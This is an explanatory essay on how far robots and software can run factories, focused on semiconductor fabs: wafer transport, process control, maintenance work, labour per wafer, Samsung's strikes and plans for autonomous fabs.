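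Brooks and Binder disagree less than it seems, because Brooks's claim is about what robots will learn from current methods, and Binder's is about what production requires if an AI system as capable as a person controls the machines. Binder's examples support his claim that crude hands can do a lot, but they are much weaker evidence about speed. A person with a hook may take several times as long over a fiddly job, and chooses work that suits the hook. A cable-operated hook also passes some force back to the wearer's shoulder, so the wearer isn't working entirely without feeling. Binder's reply is strongest on redesign, because Tesla and Amazon have already made work easier for machines by changing the product or the building, and weakest on repairs to existing equipment, which was designed for human hands.

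Robot makers have begun to add touch. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes how the company gave its package-handling robots a basic sense of touch by feeding the forces on their arms into the model that controls them. Its newer robots have touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. Amazon's Vulcan also has force sensors. All of these systems are far cruder than the 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand.

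In 2025, Benjie Holson, who spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots project, published the Humanoid Olympics, a list of household tasks that he considered beyond the robots of the time. They included using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy frying pan. By 22 December of that year, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of the tasks, using cameras and simple grippers with no sense of touch. Holson has since published a harder list, which no robot had completed when Binder wrote about it in 2026.

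Physical Intelligence's robots solved an experienced roboticist's list of hard problems within a few months. This counts against confident claims that a particular task needs human-like hands. But the company had trained its model specially for these problems, and a robot that can wash a pan on camera may still be unable to wash 1,000 pans in a row.

### From the kitchen to the factory

A factory is in some ways easier for a robot than a home, because the lighting is constant, the floor is flat, and the robot handles the same part thousands of times. Engineers can also add a fixture or a second camera where the robot performs poorly. A model that completes 56% of tasks in unfamiliar homes might therefore do much better at a single workstation, as DeepMind's result at Mercedes suggests.

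These tests include hardly any of the heavy or forceful work done in factories. Towels and toys are light, and the robot can push them around without much harm. A mechanic may have to loosen a seized bolt or push a stiff connector in while holding a heavy part in place. Binder notes that the teleoperation recordings include few examples of tools or forceful work. He thinks ordinary engineering can solve this, since industrial arms already lift up to 2,300 kilograms. However, those arms are large and usually stay in one place.

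Oil, metal dust and welding spatter can also cover a camera or make a gripper slip. In the PhAIL tests, blocking a camera lowered one model's success rate by 22 percentage points. Some of Physical Intelligence's partners had trouble with their network connections, which matters when the model controlling the robot runs on a distant computer. Two of the company's researchers said in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that real-world use exposes limits that benchmarks miss.

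Like the factory pilots, laboratory tests are too short to show much wear. Wear could affect a robot's control as well as its hardware, because a model trained on new robot hands may control worn ones badly.

Cycle time also matters more in a factory than in a home. Figure allowed its robots three minutes for each towel and one minute for each toy, and a family would probably not mind if they took longer. At BMW, the robot had 37 seconds to load three metal parts, and the welding robots could not start until it had finished.

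## Chip factories: how wafers are moved and processed without operators

Robots in homes and on factory lines often fail because objects vary or lie in awkward positions. Robots in a chip factory mostly avoid this problem because they handle wafers of one size, in standard boxes that always arrive the same way round. This allowed chipmakers to take operators out of most routine production more than 20 years ago.

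### Why chipmakers wanted people out

People shed skin flakes and fibres, even in clean-room suits, and a particle too small to see can ruin a chip. From the 1960s, workers carried wafers between machines in open cassettes. The wafers picked up particles from the room air on the way, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SMIF for wafer transfer*.

The work is also very repetitive. Machines deposit a layer of material, coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it and etch away what isn't needed, then repeat the process. An advanced processor such as Intel's Itanium needed 30 to 40 rounds of patterning, according to IEEE Spectrum (2007).

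A single wrong step can ruin a whole batch of wafers, called a lot. If workers made a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 steps, about 5% of lots would have at least one such mistake after 500 steps. At IBM's older fabs, employees scanned bar codes and carried each lot to the next machine, and occasionally they took it to the wrong one. By 2005 a full carrier could hold $2 million worth of finished chips, according to Automation World's *Making Every Chip Count* (2005).

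### From IBM's first automated line to 300 mm wafers

In the early 1970s, IBM tried to automate a whole chip line at East Fishkill, New York, in a project called SWIFT. A memory chip then took more than a month to make, but machines worked on each wafer for less than 48 hours, so the wafer spent over 90% of the time waiting. Bill Harding, who ran SWIFT, wanted to finish a wafer in a day.

His engineers processed wafers one at a time and dropped some cleaning steps, which a wafer doesn't need if it moves quickly to the next machine. They enclosed the machines in five groups, and a monorail carried wafers between these groups and the machines that exposed the patterns. Computers tracked every wafer, and small buffers held wafers while technicians repaired a machine. Only lining up each wafer for exposure still needed an operator.

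The line made five continuous runs in 1974 and early 1975, the longest lasting 12 days. A wafer took about 20 hours to pass through the line, including 14 hours of processing. The share of working chips eventually equalled the best from IBM's conventional line. Output averaged 58 wafers a day, 83% of the design maximum, and unreliable equipment was the main weakness. IBM had planned a full-scale version of the line for a computer that it then cancelled.

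SWIFT took five hours per patterned layer, a speed no fab has matched since. The fastest modern fabs take 19 hours, and the industry average is 36. Modern layers are more complicated, but that explains only part of the difference.

A later IBM line put wafers in portable enclosures so that people could work in ordinary clothes. The enclosures were usually dirtier than the factory air, according to the Chip History Center's *ASYST SMIF system*. In the 1980s Hewlett-Packard developed a better version, a closed pod that docks with a matching port on the machine. The air around the wafers hardly moves, so few particles reach them. In experiments, the pods cut contamination to as little as a tenth of the level in a conventional clean room. *Particle and Material Control Automation System for VLSI Manufacturing* (Brain, 1987) describes ports that also read data attached to the pod and use it to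 control the processing, so that a lot cannot go through the wrong step.

People could still carry those pods, but that became much harder around 2000, when chipmakers began moving from wafers 200 mm across to ones 300 mm across, which have 2.25 times the area. Twenty-five of the larger wafers weigh about 3.2 kg, versus 1.3 kg for the smaller ones, and the pod brings the total to roughly 8 kg. Lifting that hundreds of times a shift would injure people, so overhead transport became standard.

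IBM opened a 300 mm fab at East Fishkill in 2002 and described it as the world's first fully automated chip line. Software decided which product each machine should run next. People touched a wafer only when loading it into a carrier at the start, when taking it out about a month later, or when a machine failed, according to eWeek's *IBMs Chip Plant Elevates Automation* (2005). An IBM manager put the cost of fully automating a fab at $100 million or more, at least 4% of the $2.5 billion this one cost.

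IBM called this "touchless" automation and said it wasn't trying to build a fab without people. *SEMI Forum Highlights Emerging Technologies* (2005) reports that staff watched for errors and corrected them. IBM said the plant needed fewer employees than it otherwise would have, but gave no number.

### One carrier's trip through a fab

A 300 mm fab carries wafers in closed plastic boxes called FOUPs (front-opening unified pods), which have a door at the front. Each FOUP holds up to 25 wafers and may sit in storage between steps.

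The manufacturing execution system, the fab's central software, records every lot and the steps it still needs. A dispatching program ranks the lots waiting for each machine (or "tool") by priority, due date and any limit on how long the wafers may wait. Dispatching has traditionally followed fixed rules. In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025), Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues used data from real fabs to test programs that learn to dispatch.

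Once the dispatcher has chosen a lot, the central software sends a request to the material control system, which picks a route through the fab's storage units, lifts and tracks. Another program assigns an overhead vehicle. The vehicles run on one-way rails under the ceiling. Software chooses a branch at every fork, and separate safety controls keep the vehicles apart. *Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fab track with 608 destinations and up to 200 vehicles.

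The vehicle stops above the tool and lowers the FOUP onto a shelf called a load port. The tool reads the FOUP's identity tag, and the fab's computers select the recipe the tool will use. A recipe sets conditions such as temperatures, gas flows and times.

A robot at the front of the tool then takes out the wafers. In a cluster tool, several processing chambers surround a second robot. Wafers enter through a load lock, a small chamber that keeps the room air out, and the second robot carries them from one chamber to the next. *ReflecSched* (2025), a scheduling paper, uses an example with five chambers and a two-armed robot. It explains that the robot has to time its moves carefully, because a wafer that stays too long in a chamber can develop defects.

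Sensors record the whole process. *Semiconductor Fabs III* estimates that a fab with 1,000 tools, each reporting 250 signals, collects about 125 gigabytes an hour, much of which nobody looks at. Fault-detection software compares the signals with those from normal runs and can stop a tool if its signals are abnormal.

Some wafers next go to a measuring tool. The results let run-to-run control, another program, correct the recipe for the next lot. Suppose a tool deposits a film of thickness *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the time, *b* is the deposition rate and *a* is an offset that drifts as the tool gets dirty. After each measurement, a common version of the program updates its estimate of the offset:

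*a*(new) = λ(*y* − *bt*) + (1 − λ)*a*(old)

It then sets the next run's time to (target − *a*(new))/*b*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the program reacts. Suppose the target is 100 nanometres, the rate is 2 nanometres a second, the old offset is zero, and a 50-second run produces only 96 nanometres. With λ = 0.5, the new offset is −2 nanometres and the next run lasts 51 seconds. A full correction would make it 52 seconds, but some of the error is probably random, and correcting for random errors would make the films less consistent.

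Shortly before the tool finishes, it can send the fab's computers the time when the FOUP will be ready, so a vehicle can already be on its way. The FOUP then goes to its next tool or back into storage.

All this depends on tools from many manufacturers using the same messages. The trade body SEMI issued the first standards for these messages in the 1980s and greatly extended them in the late 1990s for 300 mm fabs (SEMI, 2025). Toolmakers had to comply to sell to those fabs. Few other industries have imposed a common standard so strictly.

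| Standard | What it lets tools, vehicles and the fab's computers do |
|---|---|
| SECS/GEM | Exchange commands, events and status reports in a common format |
| E84 | Confirm that a vehicle can safely put down or pick up a carrier |
| E87 | Identify carriers and manage load ports |
| E40 and E94 | Specify the wafers and recipe for each job, and the order of jobs |
| E90 and E157 | Follow each wafer and each processing step inside the tool |
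| E116 | Record when the tool is working, idle or blocked |
| EDA | Send large amounts of sensor data through a separate channel |

### What the automation achieved

Chipmakers rarely publish how many moves their machines make without human help, how long deliveries take or how much each worker produces. Infineon's site in Dresden is a partial exception. The company had automated 92% of processes at the 20-year-old factory by 2022, according to the City of Dresden's *Semiconductor technology 4.0* (2022). The factory had over 200 robots, about 100 of which loaded and unloaded tools.

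The site also had about 2,000 staff, or nearly ten for every robot. As in car plants, the percentage is a share of processes, not of working hours.

Chips are still slow to produce, despite automation. Chipmakers divide a wafer's total time in the fab into processing, waiting and transport, according to *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026). They call the total "cycle time", a term that car plants use for the interval between finished cars. Industry figures in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) show that a wafer's cycle time averaged about 12 weeks in 2021, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips.

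Much of that is waiting, because tools are expensive, so fabs try to keep them busy, and busy tools have long queues. In the simplest queueing model, if a tool is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average processing time. Each lot waits on average for 4 processing times if the tool is busy 80% of the time, and 19 if it is busy 95% of the time.

Removing operators eliminates the delays that occur when lots wait for someone to notice them or tools sit idle because nobody has brought the next job. Golra, in *Why Automation, Not Wafer Size, Determines Semiconductor Fab Cycle Time*, argues that eliminating these delays matters more than vehicle speed. He works for a company that sells software for connecting tools and gives no before-and-after figures, but research on transport supports him. Yin, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Assisted Congestion-Aware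 Route Scheduling for Semiconductor Fab Material Control Systems*, used records from a display-panel factory to train software that avoids congested routes. In a simulation, the software cut average delivery time by 16.4%, but the number of completed deliveries hardly changed.

Gu and colleagues' learned routing was the fastest method with 150 or 200 vehicles, but an ordinary shortest-path program was faster with 100. Both projects improve vehicles that already run without drivers, so they would save time but very little labour.

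*Between Spark and Silicon* cites an industry analysis that links AI to a 3–5% increase in the throughput of some fab equipment. It cautions that speeding up one tool may not help if another is the bottleneck. But a small gain at the bottleneck can matter a lot. In the queueing model, speeding up a tool by 4% when it was busy 95% of the time almost halves the wait. Because AI chips are in such demand, a fab would probably use the added capacity to start more wafers, and the queue would grow back.

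### Older fabs and packaging plants

Many 200 mm fabs opened before overhead transport was common and relied on carts, open cassettes and basic links between tools and computers. Their owners can add automation later, usually starting with one busy area. Where the ceiling is too low for tracks, mobile robots can carry the wafers across the floor. Infineon says it added automation to its 200 mm line in Dresden, which it now calls the most highly automated in the world, and designed its 300 mm line for full automation from the start. New 200 mm fabs often have the same systems as 300 mm ones, so wafer size no longer indicates how automated a fab is.

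Packaging and testing plants began automating much later than fabs. An article published by SEMI describes full automation as normal in fabs but only beginning in packaging. Many packaging and testing plants are in Southeast Asia, where cheap labour gave companies little reason to automate.

Packaging work is also less uniform than fab work. A wafer stays whole in the fab, but a packaging plant cuts it into separate chips, and the trays and frames that hold them keep changing. An executive at Amkor, a large packaging company, told Semiconductor Engineering that packaging therefore needs more customised automation than a fab. Packaging companies had also not traditionally used SEMI's communication standards.

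ASE, another packaging company, began converting its plants in 2015. By 2021 it had 25 lights-out factories and had trained more than 600 automation engineers. It required new machines to meet the standards and wrote software to translate the data from old ones. This shows that late starters can catch up quickly, but without the size of each factory or the number of interventions, it's hard to say how far ASE has gone.

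### What chipmakers mean by an autonomous fab

Mark da Silva, who then ran SEMI's smart-manufacturing programme, told Semiconductor Engineering that a factory running in the dark is "not a realistic goal". He preferred to define a fully automated factory as one that "can run without intervention for a period of time". A fab that ran for a weekend without intervention would meet that definition, although a wafer spends about 12 weeks in the fab.

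After a workshop in March 2026, SEMI described the lights-out factory as a concrete engineering plan. The workshop covered process control, defect detection, wafer routing and the prediction of equipment failures. DIGITIMES's promotional article *The 'Lights-Out' Factory* uses the phrase for fully automated, round-the-clock production with AI. IBM's 300 mm fab already ran day and night in 2005, with people working two 12-hour shifts.

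SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, wants an autonomous fab by 2030. Doh Seung-yong, its head of digital transformation, told a conference in March that demand for AI was growing faster than chipmakers could build fabs, so the company also had to get more out of its existing ones (The Korea Times, 2026). The goal is therefore at least as much to raise output as to reduce staff.

Much of SK Hynix's plan concerns decision-making. "Operational AI" will help optimise production, find defects and schedule maintenance, according to Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030*. Doh said the AI had already cut the time for tasks such as maintenance and defect analysis by more than half. The company will also use AI to improve its overhead vehicles and automate work that still depends heavily on people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to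 Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*.

A third part is a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the fab in which engineers can try out changes. SK Telecom, a sister company of SK hynix, announced in June that it had built one with Nvidia's software, after Samsung and TSMC had done the same, according to *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* (Buntz, 2026). Samsung's will help with planning, logistics and spotting anomalies. Nvidia, which sells the software and the chips that run it, calls Samsung's twin "a significant step toward a fully autonomous fab". Engineers can use a twin to predict where vehicles will get stuck, but a person or a machine still has to clear the track.

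Samsung has gone further in planning to automate the physical work. In June it was sharing live production data with its equipment suppliers to prepare for an unmanned fab, according to TechNews's *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). The headline presents the project as protection against strikes. In November, ETNews's *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026) reported that Samsung's chip division had set up a robotics team. The team plans to choose outside robot makers by the end of 2026, test their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028. Samsung will also show its first humanoid for precision manufacturing in January 2027, according to *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* (Kim, 2026).

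A fab described as "highly automated" today can still need manual work. Samsung's machines already do most of the wafer transport, so the robotics team will concentrate on the remaining manual work, which includes maintaining the tools, supplying parts and looking after the building.

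## Chip factories: the work people still do

Machines carry and process the wafers in a modern fab, but a large one still employs thousands of people. TSMC's site in Arizona has about 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026). AZ Big Media reports that the company expects to double that number once it has three fabs there. That works out at roughly 2,000 people per fab. Micron, an American memory chip maker, is building four fabs in Clay, New York, over more than 20 years and expects them to employ about 9,000 people (Micron, 2026). Micron is clearly planning for fabs with staff, though companies that want public money have a reason to promise many jobs.

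### Who works in a fab

Most TSMC employees are either engineers, who need a degree, or technicians, who don't, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). A job advertisement for the Arizona site, TSMC's *Join the World's Leading Semiconductor Innovator* (2025), lists five kinds of technician, all of which are in the table.

| Job | Typical work |
|---|---|
| Process engineer | Sets the recipes and finds the causes of defects |
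| Process technician | Runs test wafers and checks lots that software has put on hold |
| Equipment engineer or technician | Cleans, adjusts and repairs the tools |
| Manufacturing specialist | Watches the flow of lots and clears stoppages |
| Mask technician | Looks after the plates that carry the chip patterns |
| Facilities technician | Maintains the supply of power, air, water, gases and chemicals |
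| Toolmaker's field engineer | Installs tools and deals with faults that the fab's own staff can't fix |

Few of these people operate machines in the ordinary sense. In a guide for applicants, Micron (2025) suggests that equipment technicians learn about circuits, schematics and hand tools, and it welcomes military experience with aircraft electronics or nuclear equipment. TSMC trains its new Arizona technicians for two to four months. The field engineers work for toolmakers such as ASML and Lam Research, so they don't appear in a chipmaker's headcount.

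### Thirteen hours per wafer

TSMC shipped the equivalent of 12.9 million 300 mm wafers in 2024, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). It had 83,825 employees at the end of that year, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. That is 154 wafers per employee, or about 13 hours of labour per wafer if each employee worked 2,000 hours. A wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest AI chips, so each chip took about 13 minutes of labour, and each working chip took somewhat more because some chips were defective.

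In 2019 TSMC had about 51,000 employees and shipped about 10.1 million wafers, which is about ten hours of labour per wafer. Labour per wafer rose by almost 30% over the next five years, although TSMC's fabs did not become less automated. Advanced wafers go through more steps than older ones, and TSMC was hiring researchers, as well as staff for fabs that had not opened yet. A company-wide average can't separate these causes from work on the factory floor.

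The labour per wafer is probably higher in Arizona. TSMC originally planned for the first fab there to process 20,000 wafers a month. At that rate, 3,000 people would work about 25 hours per wafer, though some of them are preparing for the next two fabs.

### One maintenance job, step by step

An etch tool removes material from a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma also wears away parts of the chamber and leaves residue on the walls, which eventually flakes onto the wafers if nobody removes it. Technicians therefore have to open the chamber regularly.

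| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | The tool stops taking wafers, clears out its gases and cools down | Machine, but a technician locks off the power and gas |
| Vent | Clean gas fills the chamber until the pressure matches the room's | Machine |
| Open | A technician undoes the fasteners and raises the lid, often with a hoist | Person |
| Clean | A technician wipes or scrapes off the residue | Person, or a robot for the side walls of some tools |
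| Replace parts | Worn rings, liners and seals come out and new ones go in | Person, or a robot for a few standard parts |
| Seal | A technician checks the seals, closes the lid and tightens the bolts | Person, or a robot for some of the bolts |
| Pump down | Pumps restore the vacuum and the tool tests itself for leaks | Machine, but a person has to find and fix any leak |
| Requalify | The tool processes test wafers, and other tools measure them | Mostly machine, but an engineer investigates bad results |

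Maintenance on a deposition tool follows the same order. Many of these tools clean themselves with a reactive gas between wafers, so technicians need to open them less often. Some etch tools can use their own wafer-handling robot to replace the ring around the wafer without opening the chamber.

Attendees at SEMI's March 2026 workshop heard that fab managers spend 40% to 70% of their time dealing with unexpected equipment failures, and that an unplanned stoppage can cost up to $1 million an hour.

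### A robot that maintains etch tools

In December 2024 Lam Research, which makes etch and deposition tools, introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro. *Lam Research's Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* (Oitzman, 2024) describes it as a robot arm on a cart. Someone moves the cart to a tool and docks it, and a technician or engineer operates the arm remotely. Several advanced fabs, including Samsung's, were already using it.

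Dextro can do three jobs. It fits replaceable parts and presses them into place, with more than twice the accuracy of a person, according to Lam. It tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum, which people get wrong up to 5% of the time. It also cleans residue off the side walls, so technicians don't have to take the lower chamber apart or clean the walls themselves wearing heavy breathing equipment.

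One of these tasks takes Dextro up to 30 minutes, including docking, and takes a person two to four times as long. Lam says one Dextro can serve up to 100 chambers if each needs one visit a month. If a technician stays with the robot, it saves 30 to 90 minutes per visit, or 50 to 150 hours a month across 100 chambers, which is at most about one full-time job. If Dextro did all three tasks on every chamber, it would save one to three full-time jobs. Saving labour is therefore a minor reason to buy the robot. Reducing mistakes matters more, because a badly fitted part can ruin wafers or keep a tool out of production.

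All these figures come from Lam, which sells the robot. At its launch, Dextro worked with only two series of Lam's etch tools. Its arm can lift up to 5 kilograms, so people still need a hoist for anything heavier. Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* also notes that the robot doesn't replace the technicians. Samsung wants robots to do much more of this work, but under its current plan it won't test other companies' robots until 2027.

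### When Samsung's workers stayed away

Strikes give some idea of how a fab runs with fewer people. Samsung had its first in July 2024. Asia Business Daily reported that the union counted 6,540 strikers, including more than 5,000 from equipment, manufacturing and process development. The union told Reuters that equipment on certain lines was running more slowly, according to The Express Tribune's *S.Korea's Samsung Electronics union announces strike*. After three days the union extended the strike indefinitely, but Samsung said production had not been disrupted, according to ABC News' *Samsung Electronics workers announce 'indefinite' strike*. The market-research firm TrendForce said automated fabs need few people to keep running.

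A protest in April 2026 had a much clearer effect. Many workers attended a rally at Pyeongtaek and then skipped the night shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Output fell by 18.4% on Samsung's memory lines and by 58.1% at its foundry, the division that makes chips to other companies' designs. Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* gives the figures for each line.

| Lines | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
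|---|---|---|
| Memory, Hwaseong | 11.3% | 33.1% |
| Memory, Pyeongtaek | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Foundry, all sites | 42.7% | 74.3% |

The newspaper attributes the difference to the products. A memory line makes large numbers of a few standard chips, while a foundry may make hundreds of different ones at once and needs skilled people at more steps. The difference matters for AI because foundries make the processors and memory lines make the chips that supply them with data.

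Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026) attributes the figures to the union, which wanted the protest to look effective. They also count wafers moved between tools that night, not wafers finished, as TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026) explains. A batch of wafers that missed a step overnight could have caught up the next day unless it was waiting for a bottleneck tool. Without knowing how many workers stayed away, we can't estimate what would have happened if all of them had.

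The union then planned an 18-day strike from 21 May. Samsung prepared with a "warm-down", in which a fab slows production gradually to avoid damaging partly processed wafers, according to Financial News' *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike* (2026). The newspaper reported that Samsung started about 30% fewer wafers than usual on some lines. Samsung was also taking about 15,000 carriers, holding some 360,000 wafers, out of the automated transport and storage system at Pyeongtaek. Asia Business Daily's *We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside* reports that Samsung feared the system might stop and trap them.

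A court ordered the union to leave normal staffing in place for safety and to protect the equipment and wafers. Samsung said this would take 7,087 people a day, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026). Of these, 2,396 would handle safety and 4,691 would look after the equipment and wafers. The total is about 9% of the 78,000 people in Samsung's chip division. The unions replied that weekend staffing would be enough, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

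Samsung had an incentive to give a high number, because the workers it listed could not strike. Still, its figure is one of the few published estimates of how many people a chipmaker needs just to keep its fabs from deteriorating. The strike never happened, because the workers approved a deal with Samsung (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*).

Lockdowns and earthquakes are less informative about how long a fab could run by itself. When the Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan in January 2020, the chipmaker Yangtze Memory kept its fab there running, but it had special permission to bring in staff and supplies. After a strong earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC evacuated some of its fabs. Staff soon went back in, and TSMC had more than 70% of its tools working again within ten hours. This shows how quickly experienced people can restart a fab,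 but it wasn't a test of running without them because the shaking had stopped many of the tools.

### A night is not a year

If technicians open each etch chamber for maintenance once a month and spread the work evenly, about 1% of chambers fall due during an eight-hour shift. Missing one night of maintenance therefore does almost no harm. After a week without maintenance, nearly a quarter of the chambers would be overdue, and after a month all of them would be. A wafer needs hundreds of steps, and it can't get past a step that has no working tool.

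Missed maintenance therefore can't explain why Samsung's foundry slowed so much in a single night. More likely, tools stopped for small faults, or software put lots on hold, and nobody was there to deal with them. A fab without people would face both these interruptions and missed maintenance. Better software might prevent or resolve many of the interruptions within a few years, but it can't do physical maintenance such as replacing a worn seal.

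An engineer quoted by ZDNet expected that, with too few staff, tools would go out of service one by one and disrupt the rest of the line. Poor equipment maintenance alone could reduce memory output by 10% to 20%, according to TrendForce's summary. Estimates of how long Samsung would have needed to recover from the 18-day strike ranged from two or three weeks to more than a month, and assumed that the staff would return.

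### Could newcomers restart the fabs?

In Lee's thought experiment, those people are gone for good and only the machines and textbooks remain. He guesses that a restart might take decades, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know something small, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

TSMC's expansion to Arizona supports part of this. Shilov, of Tom's Hardware, reports that about half the staff there came from Taiwan. TSMC sent people even though it could send every manual and recipe electronically. But some of them may have gone because Arizona had too few trained workers, rather than because they knew things that nobody could write down.

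Chipmakers are also writing down more of what their employees know. TSMC began a register of trade secrets in 2013, and its employees had made 656,387 entries by the end of 2025. These entries could help train an AI system. But TSMC uses the register to reward inventions, and a technician may not think to record the sound a pump makes before it fails.

Cotra first replied to Lee that companies would train AI systems to do what the Taiwanese specialists do, because it would be profitable. Lee doubted that the reward would be large. He said a chipmaker would save some salaries, but he questioned whether its fabs would run much faster. Cotra answered that the main reward would be more fabs, because TSMC isn't expanding fast enough for the AI companies.

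TSMC's accounts support Cotra on this point. The company made an operating profit of about $4,100 per wafer in 2025. At an assumed $40 an hour, the 13 hours of labour per wafer cost $520. Eliminating all labour would therefore have raised TSMC's profit by about as much as shipping 13% more wafers, and its shipments grew by 16% in 2025 alone. Chipmakers have a strong reason to automate any work that limits how fast they can open fabs. TSMC's chairman has said he worries about a future shortage of engineers and technicians, according to Focus Taiwan.

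Cotra and Lee agree that more fabs would be very profitable. But Lee suspects the shortage is of specialists' knowledge rather than their physical work, since the routine tasks are mostly automated already. If he is right, robots alone would not help much, but an AI system that had learned what the specialists know would.

Cotra's second reply is that a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. How fast it could improve depends partly on how quickly the fab can produce results. An experiment on a single step can give a result the same day. But a wafer takes about 12 weeks to go through the whole process, so an experiment that needs finished chips can run only about four times a year, however capable the system is. Testing many variations at once helps a great deal, but it doesn't shorten each round.

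Lee's "decades" seems too long for restarting a process that already worked, because the fab's computers would still hold the recipes and years of sensor data. Developing a new process is harder. Even with all its machines and experts, Intel took about three years longer than planned to get its 10-nanometre process into large-scale production. Lee's scenario is also harsher than most forms of automation, in which an AI system would work beside the specialists for years before anyone left.

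### Building the fabs and the tools

Fabs also need people to build them. Micron expects to have about 4,200 construction workers on its New York site every day at the peak, according to ConstructConnect, which covers the building industry. That is nearly twice the 2,250 people it plans to employ at each finished fab. Construction will continue in stages until 2041. Micron has already delayed the opening of the first fab by two to three years and now expects the first wafer in 2030.

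If building a fab takes an average of 2,000 people three years, that is 6,000 worker-years, about as much as the fab's own staff work in its first two and a half years. If the number of fabs grew quickly, a large part of the labour would go into building them. Electricians, welders and pipefitters do much of the construction, on a site that changes from week to week and is far less orderly than a finished fab.

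Chipmaking tools need skilled assembly too. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each has about 100,000 parts. ASML estimated that installing its newest model would take 250 engineers about six months, or 125 worker-years. In 2024 the company had about 44,000 employees and sold about 420 lithography machines of all kinds, which is more than 100 worker-years per machine sold, not counting work by suppliers.

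ASML sold only 44 EUV machines that year. A carmaker can spread the cost of an automated station over hundreds of thousands of cars, but a station that fits one part to 44 machines would sit idle nearly all the time. General-purpose robots make more sense here than special-purpose ones, provided they are skilled and careful enough. They would also have to be very reliable, because an EUV machine costs well over $100 million.

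Fabs also constantly use up parts and materials, including chamber rings, seals, pump parts, and extremely pure gases and light-sensitive films. Often only a few companies can make them. An unstaffed fab would stop when it ran out of any essential item. Automating these suppliers is harder to justify than automating a large fab, because many of them make small batches of specialised products.

### What Terafab has shown so far

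In March 2026 Elon Musk announced Terafab, a joint chip-making project of Tesla and SpaceX that would begin with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin (Fortune, 2026). *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports that by August the companies were planning a 100-million-square-foot building in Grimes County, Texas, five times the size of the world's largest building.

SpaceX's TeraFab project in Grimes County is at a very early stage. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reports that in December SpaceX had filed for permits and the period for starting construction was just opening. The first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and should create 3,000 jobs. The current plan therefore still includes workers, and the site has no production record from which to judge its automation.

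Terafab's first phase, at $16.8 billion, will also pay for only a small part of the fab that a building of 100 million square feet suggests. That budget comes to $168 per square foot. Micron plans to spend over $100 billion on fabs with 2.4 million square feet of clean room, or more than $40,000 per square foot of clean room. At Micron's cost, Terafab's first phase would buy about 400,000 square feet of clean room.

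Musk also wants to do without the clean room. In January he bet that Tesla would have an advanced fab where he could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar, according to HotHardware's *Musk Says Tesla Will Build A 2nm Dirty Fab*. His reasoning, according to 3DTested, is that the factory would keep the wafers isolated from the room the whole time.

Modern fabs already do most of this by moving wafers in closed carriers. But opening a tool for maintenance exposes the inside of its chamber to the room, and any smoke or grease in the air could settle where the next wafers will go. A dirty fab would therefore need tools that stay closed for much longer, or a sealed enclosure around each tool during maintenance. Tesla and SpaceX have yet to demonstrate either. A robot would be useful for work inside the enclosure because it doesn't shed skin.

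### Which jobs could machines take over?

Engineers already know how to automate much of the remaining routine work. Software could release many of the lots that now wait for a person to check them. Amkor, the packaging company, says data analysis and automatic fault detection made its process engineers 60% more productive, according to Semiconductor Engineering. If so, the same output needs about 63% of the engineering labour it did before. Wheeled robots could make inspection rounds and deliver spare parts, because the floors are flat and the layout seldom changes.

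Toolmakers could also adopt common standards for maintenance, as they did for wafer transport. If all chambers opened the same way and had guide pins, quick-release fasteners and parts light enough for a robot arm, one robot could maintain tools from many companies. This requires no new science, but toolmakers would have to redesign a great many models, and chipmakers would have to prove that each redesigned tool still made good chips.

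No proven technology can replace people in irregular repairs. If a chamber leaks, a technician may spray helium around dozens of joints to find the bad one, take out a pump to reach it and then discover that a bolt has seized. An AI system could probably do much of the diagnosis, because the tools record so much data. But the physical repair requires forceful work in tight spaces, which robots still do poorly. For some time, it may be most practical for the AI system to find the fault and tell a less experienced person what to do. The fab would then need fewer experts, but its total repair staff would not shrink much.

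Tool installation and fab construction will probably take longer to automate, because they consist mostly of irregular work. Old factories will also keep their workers for longer than new factories will. TSMC still runs four fabs for 200 mm wafers and one for 150 mm wafers, with tools designed for people to repair. AI processors come from the newest fabs, but the robots and power supplies around them also contain chips from the old ones.

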